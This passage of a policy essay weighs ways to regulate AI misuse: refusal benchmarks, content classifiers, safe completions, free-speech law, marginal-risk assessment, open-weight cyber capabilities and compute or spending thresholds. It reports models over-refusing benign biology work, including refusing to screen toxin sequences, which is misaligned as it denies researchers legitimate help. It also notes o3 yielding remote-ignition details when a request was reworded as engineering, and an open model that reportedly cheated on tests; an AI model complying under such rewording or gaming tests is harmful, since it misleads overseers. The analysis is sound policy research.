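| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok's results suggest that a model can be cautious without refusing many benign requests. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Anthropic's four models refused 10 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 per cent of benign requests to design an enzyme. The models cited safety policy in almost all their refusals, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies rather than case-by-case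 judgement.

A high refusal rate on the dual-use prompts is not clearly a success, since those prompts still had a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a researcher might request as a first step toward an antidote. Employees of a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote the study. Protein design is much closer than most conversations to what the filters are designed to detect, so the results provide considerable evidence about how the filters affect biologists but very little about how they affect ordinary users.

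*BioFirewall* (2026), an August preprint, describes a similar test in which models screened protein sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxin sequences and 37.6 per cent of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent and 6.6 per cent, respectively. Two models from the same company can therefore refuse hazardous sequences at similar rates while one refuses nearly six times as many benign sequences as the other.

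Sorting requests by their wording also lets some harmful help through. In a test by OpenAI's researchers, the company's o3 model gave full technical details about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same details sounded more suspicious (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

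### Free speech in American law

Under the First Amendment, American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so a government defending a content rule must show that it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A few kinds of speech have no protection. The Supreme Court placed child sexual abuse images among them in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), largely because making them abuses real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors but involved no real child. Obscene images remain punishable, but a ban on wholly synthetic images is harder to defend in court than the argument about harmful outputs suggests.

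Instructions for committing crimes are harder still. In the leading case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the relatives of three people murdered in Maryland sued the publisher of a manual on contract killing that the hired killer had used. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed, holding that the First Amendment did not shield the publisher from liability for aiding and abetting murder. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and the judges saw hardly any lawful use for it. The developer of a general-purpose model does not intend criminals to use it, and the model has many lawful uses.

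Congress wrote a similar limit into 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a 1999 law on teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Sharing the information is a crime only if the speaker intends it to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. A company whose chatbot answers millions of strangers will rarely have that intent or knowledge. A law that banned answers containing this information, regardless of what the developer knew or intended, would go well beyond both precedents and would be especially hard to defend where the same information is available in a library.

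Capability rules are less open to free speech challenges than content rules, but they can still face them. A duty to test a model or protect its weights concerns how a company makes and guards a product, and it applies whatever opinions the model's answers express. But if the law also requires filters, the state is indirectly deciding which answers people may receive. A threshold defined by help with biological weapons also depends on subject matter. Even reporting duties can fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

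Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies. If other courts decide that it does, evidence of uplift could help a government defend either kind of rule. Proof that a model adds danger beyond public sources would support the claim of a compelling interest, and limiting the rule to such models would make it narrower.

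### Thresholds that switch on content filters

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a developer may refuse any request. Developers have used that freedom to put topic filters on models that reach a capability threshold. *BioFirewall* may show the effect of these filters. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none of the toxin or benign sequences. Anthropic had released it under a lower safety standard than its larger models of the time, which may explain why it behaved so differently from Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

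Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of which content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

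*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which works in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity in every conversation, using very little computing power, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more. Both stages judge the answer together with the question. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier single-stage design. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single technique that got detailed answers to all eight of the dangerous test questions. These are Anthropic's own figures. A developer can also have its classifiers reroute a request instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

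The rate of 0.05 per cent is compatible with Opus 4.7's refusal of 76.6 per cent of benign biology prompts, because the first figure is a share of all traffic and the second is a share of benign biology prompts only. If one conversation in 1,000 were legitimate work in a sensitive area of biology, a filter that blocked half of those conversations and nothing else would have an overall rate of 0.05 per cent. Developers who publish only the overall rate therefore leave out the rate for legitimate work in the sensitive area, which matters most to the people affected.

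OpenAI has tried to make judgements about content depend less on topic. Yuan and colleagues describe safe completions, a training method the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Under the new method, a model may answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, one score between 0 and 1 measures how well an answer follows the safety policy, and another measures how helpful it is. The reward is the two scores multiplied together, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

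OpenAI's policy on illegal acts used to depend on whether a user was asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which is very close to the language of uplift. A user who states an intention to hurt someone still gets a refusal, even if the information requested is harmless.

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who compared the pair on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the refusal model more helpful in 30 per cent. Among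 the biology answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7 per cent of o3's. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is weaker evidence for the method, because those two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.5, the later OpenAI model, refused more than half of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, which suggests that safe completions have not eliminated over-refusal. The method is also not a real test of uplift. It assesses one answer at a time, while a novice working on a difficult task would need help over weeks or months. The policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, also has no baseline for deciding whether an answer has lowered a barrier.

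## The case for regulating uses and strengthening defences

Capability thresholds and content rules apply to the model or its output. Advocates of a rival view argue that harm depends on who uses a model, for what purpose and against which defences, so a law about the model's abilities has the wrong target. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University.

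Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening a harmful file. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, but nothing in its wording is malicious. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. To guarantee that it never writes a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. The same problem arises in biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about bioengineering in general.

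Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they think models should refuse to make. They first included non-consensual nudes, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. They still think a blanket refusal to produce nudes is worthwhile, because users lose far less from it than they would from a refusal to write emails.

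Much of this argues against relying on refusals, and supporters of uplift thresholds could accept most of it. It also counts against using ability as a trigger, since the same ability helps both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker, and a measurement of uplift doesn't show what other obstacles the attacker faces. But a threshold can lead to vetted access rather than refusals, and vetting supplies some of the missing context by establishing who the user is. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong at the model and others at the point of use, and that blanket statements for either are unhelpful.

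Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want regulators to focus on how people use AI, and note that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. Developers would still have to be open about their models. In the earlier essay, they propose that anyone who hosts a model should monitor it for misuse and report what they find. Detecting misuse afterwards is easier than refusing it at the time, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes the attack itself.

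Supporters of this approach would still test models for dangerous abilities, but as an early warning for defenders. They would have outsiders run the tests, because developers have a reason not to try very hard. A developer that builds a realistic attack with its own model may have to admit that it is releasing something with offensive uses it cannot prevent.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this view into a method for assessing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It considers a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond that from existing technology or from closed models (those users can reach only through the developer). Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on the defences an attacker would meet. A model could give novices a great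 deal of uplift but add almost no marginal risk if some later barrier stopped every attempt.

The table applies the six steps to two cases. The cyber column summarises Kapoor and colleagues' February 2024 assessment. The biology column combines their remarks on the subject with the troubleshooting evidence described earlier and some general points about defences.

| Step | Cyber: finding software flaws automatically | Biology: a small group producing a known agent |
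|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to attack | People with undergraduate science training try to make and release the agent |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw that works, while defenders must deal with all of them | Information about dangerous pathogens is already online, but materials and laboratory skill are scarce |
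| 3. Existing defences | Layers of protection, defenders' own scans, and rewards for reporting flaws | Limits on dangerous materials, screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users doing this with open models | Two early studies found no significant gain over the internet in access to information; later models outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions |
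| 5. Ease of defending against new risk | Good, because the same models help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Mixed, because suppliers can tighten screening fairly quickly but new vaccines take much longer |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and stronger models do not upset the balance | Materials and hands-on skill stay hard to obtain even with a model's help |

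Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in the cyber case but considerable for non-consensual nude images, because open models had already caused demonstrated harm there and plausible defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Researchers who disagreed about open models had often been answering different parts of the question.

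The low cyber rating needs revising. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, managed 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and from isolated test systems, so they are evidence of what the model can do, not of what criminals have done with it. Still, they call into question the assumption behind the rating, which Kapoor and colleagues stated openly, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

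Assessments of marginal risk therefore go out of date as quickly as capability assessments do. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against its risks, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The method is also harder to turn into law than a capability threshold, because a developer would have to know the state of defences worldwide to tell which duties applied to its model.

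### Bottlenecks outside the model

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon must get materials and equipment, keep cultures alive without becoming infected, and spread the pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these as the hard parts. They criticised an early OpenAI study of biological risk because it compared people searching for information with and without a model, when the real question was whether AI could help an attacker get a laboratory and supplies.

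Governments can place controls at these stages without regulating AI at all. Synthetic DNA is the usual example. Laboratories order it from specialist companies, which can screen orders by comparing the requested sequences with lists of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts use AI to try to get around the controls.

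The invented three-stage attack described earlier shows how such a control can offset uplift. In that example, a model's help with the laboratory work raised the overall chance of success from 0.25 to 1 per cent. If stricter controls cut the chance of obtaining materials from 10 to 2.5 per cent, the overall chance falls back to 0.25 per cent, even with the model. The same controls hinder attackers who never use AI. However, the calculation assumes that the model does not help attackers obtain materials, and the Frontier Model Forum lists acquiring equipment among the stages where a model might help.

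AI can also strengthen these controls. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of detecting dangerous sequences and warns that restricting models could deprive defenders of such help. The *BioFirewall* test offers some support for this warning. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with most of the toxin sequences it was given to screen, even though screening depends on recognising toxins.

Computer security has no equivalent of a controlled material, so the defences have to be in the systems that attackers might target. Email filters and browser warnings stop many phishing attempts, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anybody can download them. Governments didn't restrict them, and they became standard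 tools for defenders, who can run them on systems that outsiders cannot inspect as closely.

That precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer only finds crashes, and a skilled person usually has to work out whether a crash is useful to an attacker. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, a language model, did both in one session with Anthropic's researchers, finding several flaws in a browser and combining them into a working attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the earlier transition was not painless. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

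Defences can also help after an attack has begun. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents such measures as a complement to limits on what models can do. Its framework, which *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* summarises, has three types of adaptation: avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying its consequences. For instance, if a phishing email gets past the filter, a bank can still delay a suspicious payment, or refund the customer if the money has gone.

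### How quickly abilities spread

Even a well-designed threshold may not delay the spread of a dangerous ability for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time, and only a few rich developers can reach it. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The first developer to reach that level may spend a great deal, but the cost of matching it then falls rapidly.

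Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds are fixed levels in this sense, so more developers will reach them over time. Toner compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would only have to watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil.

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models provide the best evidence of how fast this process is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated on 29 May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. A stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than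 the closed model's, gave a lag of six months.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. Leading companies also withhold some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight.

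An overall index may also hide differences between fields. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only computer security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

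AISI treats the result for long attacks as the weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the figures were not a forecast of how soon open models would match the large advances that closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

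Open models took a few months to make that next advance. An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag was longer on Epoch's separate cyber index, at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). But GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

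None of these studies measured biology separately, and AISI says not to draw conclusions about other fields from its results. But in computer security, the evidence is consistent enough to say that restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by several months to perhaps a year.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a government determined to stop the spread would have to go much further, restricting open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, and then licensing new releases. They call such measures extraordinary because the measures respond to predicted harm, burden companies that don't commit the harm themselves, and sometimes rely on emergency powers that bypass the legislature. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

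The state laws described earlier are very different from that. Legislatures passed them in the normal way, and California's law requires larger developers to publish their thresholds but does not specify which models they may release. The objection applies much more to a threshold that leads to a ban.

### What defenders can do with the time

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the arrival of a frontier model and the arrival of widely available equivalents. In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts lengthen it too, so she welcomes companies' uplift trials. On this view a capability threshold is still useful, mainly as a signal for everyone else to start preparing.

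Her suggestions for cyber defence include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests tighter screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field. Some of these measures could be completed within a six-month buffer, but a new class of vaccine would take longer to develop.

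Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of deliberately using a buffer. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, and users have to install it.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. Early access to strong models will therefore do limited good unless software companies also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

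Some organisations can adapt quickly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan share this worry and say that hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies will be at real risk.

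Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on governments paying for these defences, and they admit that governments have a poor record so far. Strengthening defences requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas giving orders to a handful of AI companies requires much less. Downstream defences may also be unfair, because the rest of society pays for them while developers keep the profits, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of no legal tool that would make developers pay their share.

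### Biology and cyber compared

The objections to relying on downstream defences are strongest in biology. If a pathogen spreads from person to person, nobody can recall it, and punishing the attacker does not stop the outbreak. The threat of prison may also do little to deter someone who is prepared to die or to kill at random. Screening could stop that person beforehand, but only if every relevant supplier does it and the lists include the sequence ordered. The American screening rules that Toner mentions, which were part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, applied to buyers with federal research funding and so left out private ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

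*AI as Normal Technology* argues that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. They will probably stop a similar share of attempts, but the number of attempts may rise if more people gain the necessary skill. If controls stopped 95 per cent of capable attackers, 20 such attackers would lead to one success on average and 80 would lead to four. Defences that were once adequate may therefore become inadequate, which is a good reason to limit access to a model that gives would-be attackers real help, as well as to improve screening.

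In computer security the harm is more often reversible. A company can restore its files from backups and fix the flaw. But it cannot recover stolen medical records, and patients may die while a hospital's systems are down. Deterrence should also work better on criminals who want money than on people who want to kill. It fails mainly when the attacker lives beyond the reach of the police or leaves no trace. Open-weight models make attackers harder to trace, because an attacker can run one privately and no host will have a record of the requests. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises the same concern about weapons of mass destruction.

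Biology has fairly few suppliers to screen, but computer security depends on millions of organisations installing fixes, and the slowest may take years. A six-month delay before open models catch up with the strongest closed ones helps a browser maker but does little for a hospital that cannot replace its old machines. Restricting the closed models is still worthwhile in cyber defence if defenders get them first, but it cannot protect organisations that have not adapted by the time an open model catches up.

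## The case for compute and company size as triggers

Applying an uplift threshold requires testing the model, and judging its marginal risk requires knowing how good the world's defences are. A regulator deciding which developers to watch next year has neither kind of information. Training compute and company spending are much easier to establish, so most laws on frontier AI start from one or both.

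### Why laws count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the best available metric for a first selection of models. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to budget for a large run anyway. The company that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Cheating is also difficult, since using less compute with the same method generally produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it less capable.

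Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, in 2024 prices. A high threshold therefore leaves out most start-ups and universities, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* counts as an advantage for competition.

Compute is more loosely connected to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

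The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the American state laws now use the same threshold.

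### Which side of the line a model falls on

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from counting operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

Suppose that a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

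6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model's training compute is above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the original 15 trillion tokens, would take 7.2 × 10^23 operations, far below both thresholds.

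Training runs of this size are hard to hide. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip then widely used for AI training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about a year.

Near the threshold, however, the compute count is open to dispute. The formula covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. A recital to the AI Act adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler wanted to exclude fine-tuning, partly because it usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. By July 2025 that reason had weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that training after the main run accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of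 the total. They also ask whether a developer that restarts a failed run from an earlier point should count that run twice. For a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the answers could determine whether the law applies.

### How compute and ability came apart

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, called compute thresholds "shortsighted" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She objected that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that no model then in use had reached 10^26. Developers were also getting more from small models through better data and training methods. A version of Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released, and an index of several measures in place of compute alone. Cohere,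 which develops models itself, warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, that developers might game the thresholds instead of reducing risk.

Comparisons like the one between Aya and BLOOM are weaker evidence than they look, because they count parameters rather than compute. As the formula implies, a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a large one. But Hooker's broader prediction, that the relationship between compute and ability would keep changing, has held up well.

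Two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better with more computing power per question. A training threshold doesn't count that power. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that this kind of reasoning was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more compute at run time, but still treats run-time compute as a serious problem for thresholds, since a model below the line might match those above it. Adding run-time compute to the count would not be simple, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no duty tied to run-time compute in the EU Act, Biden's order or Britain's emerging code of practice.

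Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger one acquires much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

Better algorithms have a similar effect across the whole industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates their contribution with the equation

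C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's ability score, F is its training compute, k is the rate at which ability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the training method. The researchers first estimate k by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe. They then calculate b for each model and measure how fast it rises. The yearly rise in b, divided by k, gives the yearly gain in efficiency on a logarithmic scale. The main analysis leaves out distilled models, so it may overstate how much compute a developer needs to reach a given ability by copying a stronger model.

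*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slow rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, still just above the European threshold. At the fast rate, it would take 2.8 × 10^22, less than a twentieth of what the 8-billion-parameter model in the example used. A legislature could not sensibly schedule reductions in its threshold from estimates this far apart. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if the trend continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

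At the same time, fixed thresholds cover more and more models. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first past 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above that threshold and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A regulator therefore has reason to lower the threshold to keep pace with models' abilities, but also to raise it to avoid burdening dozens of companies far from the frontier.

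### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but argue that a crude measure is good enough for deciding which models to look at more closely. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, developers above the line notify the government and test their models, and the results determine which safeguards they need. A developer whose model proves harmless can drop precautions it took in the meantime. The AI Act leaves some room for this, since a developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Other fields use similar filters. America's Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does.

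Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, argues that without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can often be measured only after release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that mistakes do little harm when the duty is only to register a model, because the worst result is unnecessary paperwork. It does not extend this defence to rules that prevent a developer from deploying a model.

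These arguments work well for harmless models above the threshold, but less well for dangerous models below it, because those models never reach the testing stage. A low threshold with light initial duties is therefore the better design. Transformer suggested raising the threshold whenever tests at one level of compute found nothing dangerous. That was reasonable in 2024, but some developers now cannot rule out meaningful help to novices, so the condition is no longer met.

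Transformer also suggests covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge". Public benchmarks might be good enough for such a rough comparison, but developers would have a new reason to do badly on them.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole firms because a bank's services change constantly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe service risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product.

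This approach covers dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also combine a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological threats with a weaker model that has it. Companies could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they had found in their systems, so the law would not have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers keep modifying old ones.

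Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous capabilities to decide whom the law covers. If finding such a capability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. Anthropic said something similar about its own former policy. With a spending trigger, developers can't avoid coverage by not looking, but a covered company still has a reason not to look if its duties depend on its test results.

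A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Spending is also a better guide than revenue to what an investor-funded laboratory might build. California applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but such a laboratory can spend billions before it earns that much.

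### What each filter misses

The table applies a compute threshold and the sample spending trigger to five invented cases.

| Case | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $1 billion a year on R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company's new flagship model | Yes | Yes |
| A small model that the same company distils from the flagship | No | Yes |
| A start-up's first large model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Probably not |
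| A small firm's adaptation of a strong open-weight model | Only if the law counts the original training | No |
| A university's specialised biological model | No | No |

The small firm can add very little compute of its own. If it fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 10 billion tokens of specialist text, it would use about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 1/1,500 of the original run. If the original developer's compute were counted too, the adapted model would again be covered by a compute threshold, but the firm would still be far too small to meet a spending or revenue test.

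Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer for that case. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and note that strict limits on possessing strong models would threaten personal liberty.

Triggers designed for general-purpose models miss specialised biological models, which may predict protein structures or work with genetic sequences but be useless for general tasks. Biden's order gave models trained mainly on biological sequence data their own threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model estimated to have passed it. They were unsure whether the threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general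 models, so many more laboratories can build them, and their capabilities depend more on the quality of the data. The order's revocation ended this partial coverage. The sample spending trigger would not restore it at any dollar figure, because it counts only research aimed at general-purpose models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under review. One could cover general ability and others particular risks. For biology, a sensible trigger might combine the type of training data with the tasks the model performs. The duties it imposed would have to be light, since most of the laboratories it covered would be doing ordinary research.

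### Who is examined and what they must do

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace each other. A developer should come under examination if it meets either a compute or a spending threshold, because each catches some of what the other misses. Meeting either one would justify requiring the developer to notify the regulator, protect its weights and training methods, and admit outside testers, since these duties make sense before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. Measured uplift should then determine whether the developer must restrict access, add safeguards or hold back a release.

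Maldonado would go further and have Congress ask CAISI for a regularly updated definition of frontier models based on capability. If that definition followed the leading models, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does, it would keep the number of regulated companies small. But as better models appeared, it would eventually exempt older ones from examination, even those that could still help a novice make a weapon.

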